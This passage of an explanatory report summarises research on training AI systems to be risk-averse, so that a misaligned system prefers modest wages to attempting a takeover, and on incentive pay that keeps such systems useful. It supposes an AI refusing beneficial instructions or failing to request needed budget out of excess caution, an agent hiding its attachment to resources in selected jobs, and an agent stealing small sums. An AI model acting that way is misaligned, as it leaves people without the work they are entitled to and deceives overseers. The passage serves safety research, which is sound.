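where w is the system's own wealth in dollars and α sets how cautious it is. With α at 0.01, the system prefers a certain $40, with a utility of 0.330, to an even chance of $100 or nothing, with an expected utility of 0.316. It also prefers a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. A misaligned system of this kind might therefore accept modest wages instead of attempting a takeover, unless it was more confident that the takeover would succeed than that people would pay it.

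Such a system need not be too timid for business, because its caution applies to its own wealth and its employer can choose how to pay it. Human traders are cautious about their own money, but hedge funds pay them bonuses that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's. Suppose an employer scores results from 0 to just under 1 and pays −ln(1 − y)/α for a score of y. The system's utility then rises in a straight line with the score. A score of 0.4 would earn it about $51, a score of 0.9 about $230, and a score of 0 nothing. It would prefer an even chance of scoring 0.9 or 0 to a certain 0.4, as its employer would want, because the gamble's expected score is 0.45. With this utility function, the same payments work however rich the system already is.

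Forethought also considers whether training would change what a system values or only confuse it. Imagine a system that wants paperclips, is risk-neutral about them, and knows that each unit of resources makes one more. If training makes it cautious about resources, the system must now want something different, be mistaken about what resources can do, or be irrational. The paper conjectures that a change in wants is the most likely of the three, because mistakes or irrationality would make the system perform badly in the rest of its training.

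This reasoning applies to decorrelation only if training still includes jobs where money is short. An office agent that stops raising money in well-funded jobs might have lost its attachment to money, or it might have come to believe that money is never useful. Jobs where money is short penalise that false belief but not a loss of attachment. Full decorrelation, which makes gathering resources worthless on average, weakens the pressure that keeps the agent's beliefs accurate. The reasoning also doesn't rule out an agent that keeps its attachment and learns which jobs to hide it in.

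Training an agent to be cautious could make it less useful. An overly cautious agent might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to working for a larger but less certain wage. One that cares about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because it slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe. Caution might also spread to other behavior, because models learn from text in which many cautious characters are generally timid or unambitious. An office agent that resembled them might not ask for the budget it needed. Forethought reports early experiments in which caution learned with small sums carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous ones. The case that cautious agents would stay useful, however, is an argument about incentives, so developers would still have to compare how much work cautious and ordinary agents get done.
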